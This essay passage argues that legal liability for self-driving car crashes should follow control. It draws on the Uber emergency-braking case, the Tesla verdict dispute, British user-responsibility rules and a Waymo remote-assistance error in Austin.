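The argument for making liability follow control is that the party that can most easily reduce a risk should have a reason to do so. Uber could have restored emergency braking in every car at once, whereas Vasquez could only try to stay alert in one. Business groups reply that large awards discourage innovation. In the Tesla appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to any duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that liability encourages safer products (Curley,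 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an interest in the answer, but the Chamber's position would let a whole industry avoid liability by leaving out the same safeguard.

Control is a better basis for responsibility than proximity, as long as it includes control over the conditions in which people work. The British rules come close to this. They hold users responsible for what they can choose, such as tampering with the car or ignoring a takeover request, and the company for how the car drives. The same approach would suit the case in Austin where a remote agent wrongly told a Waymo car that no school bus had active signals. If the agent answered carelessly, the employer could retrain or dismiss them. But Waymo chose the question, the possible answers and how much the car would rely on a single reply, so it should be responsible to anyone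 the car injures.
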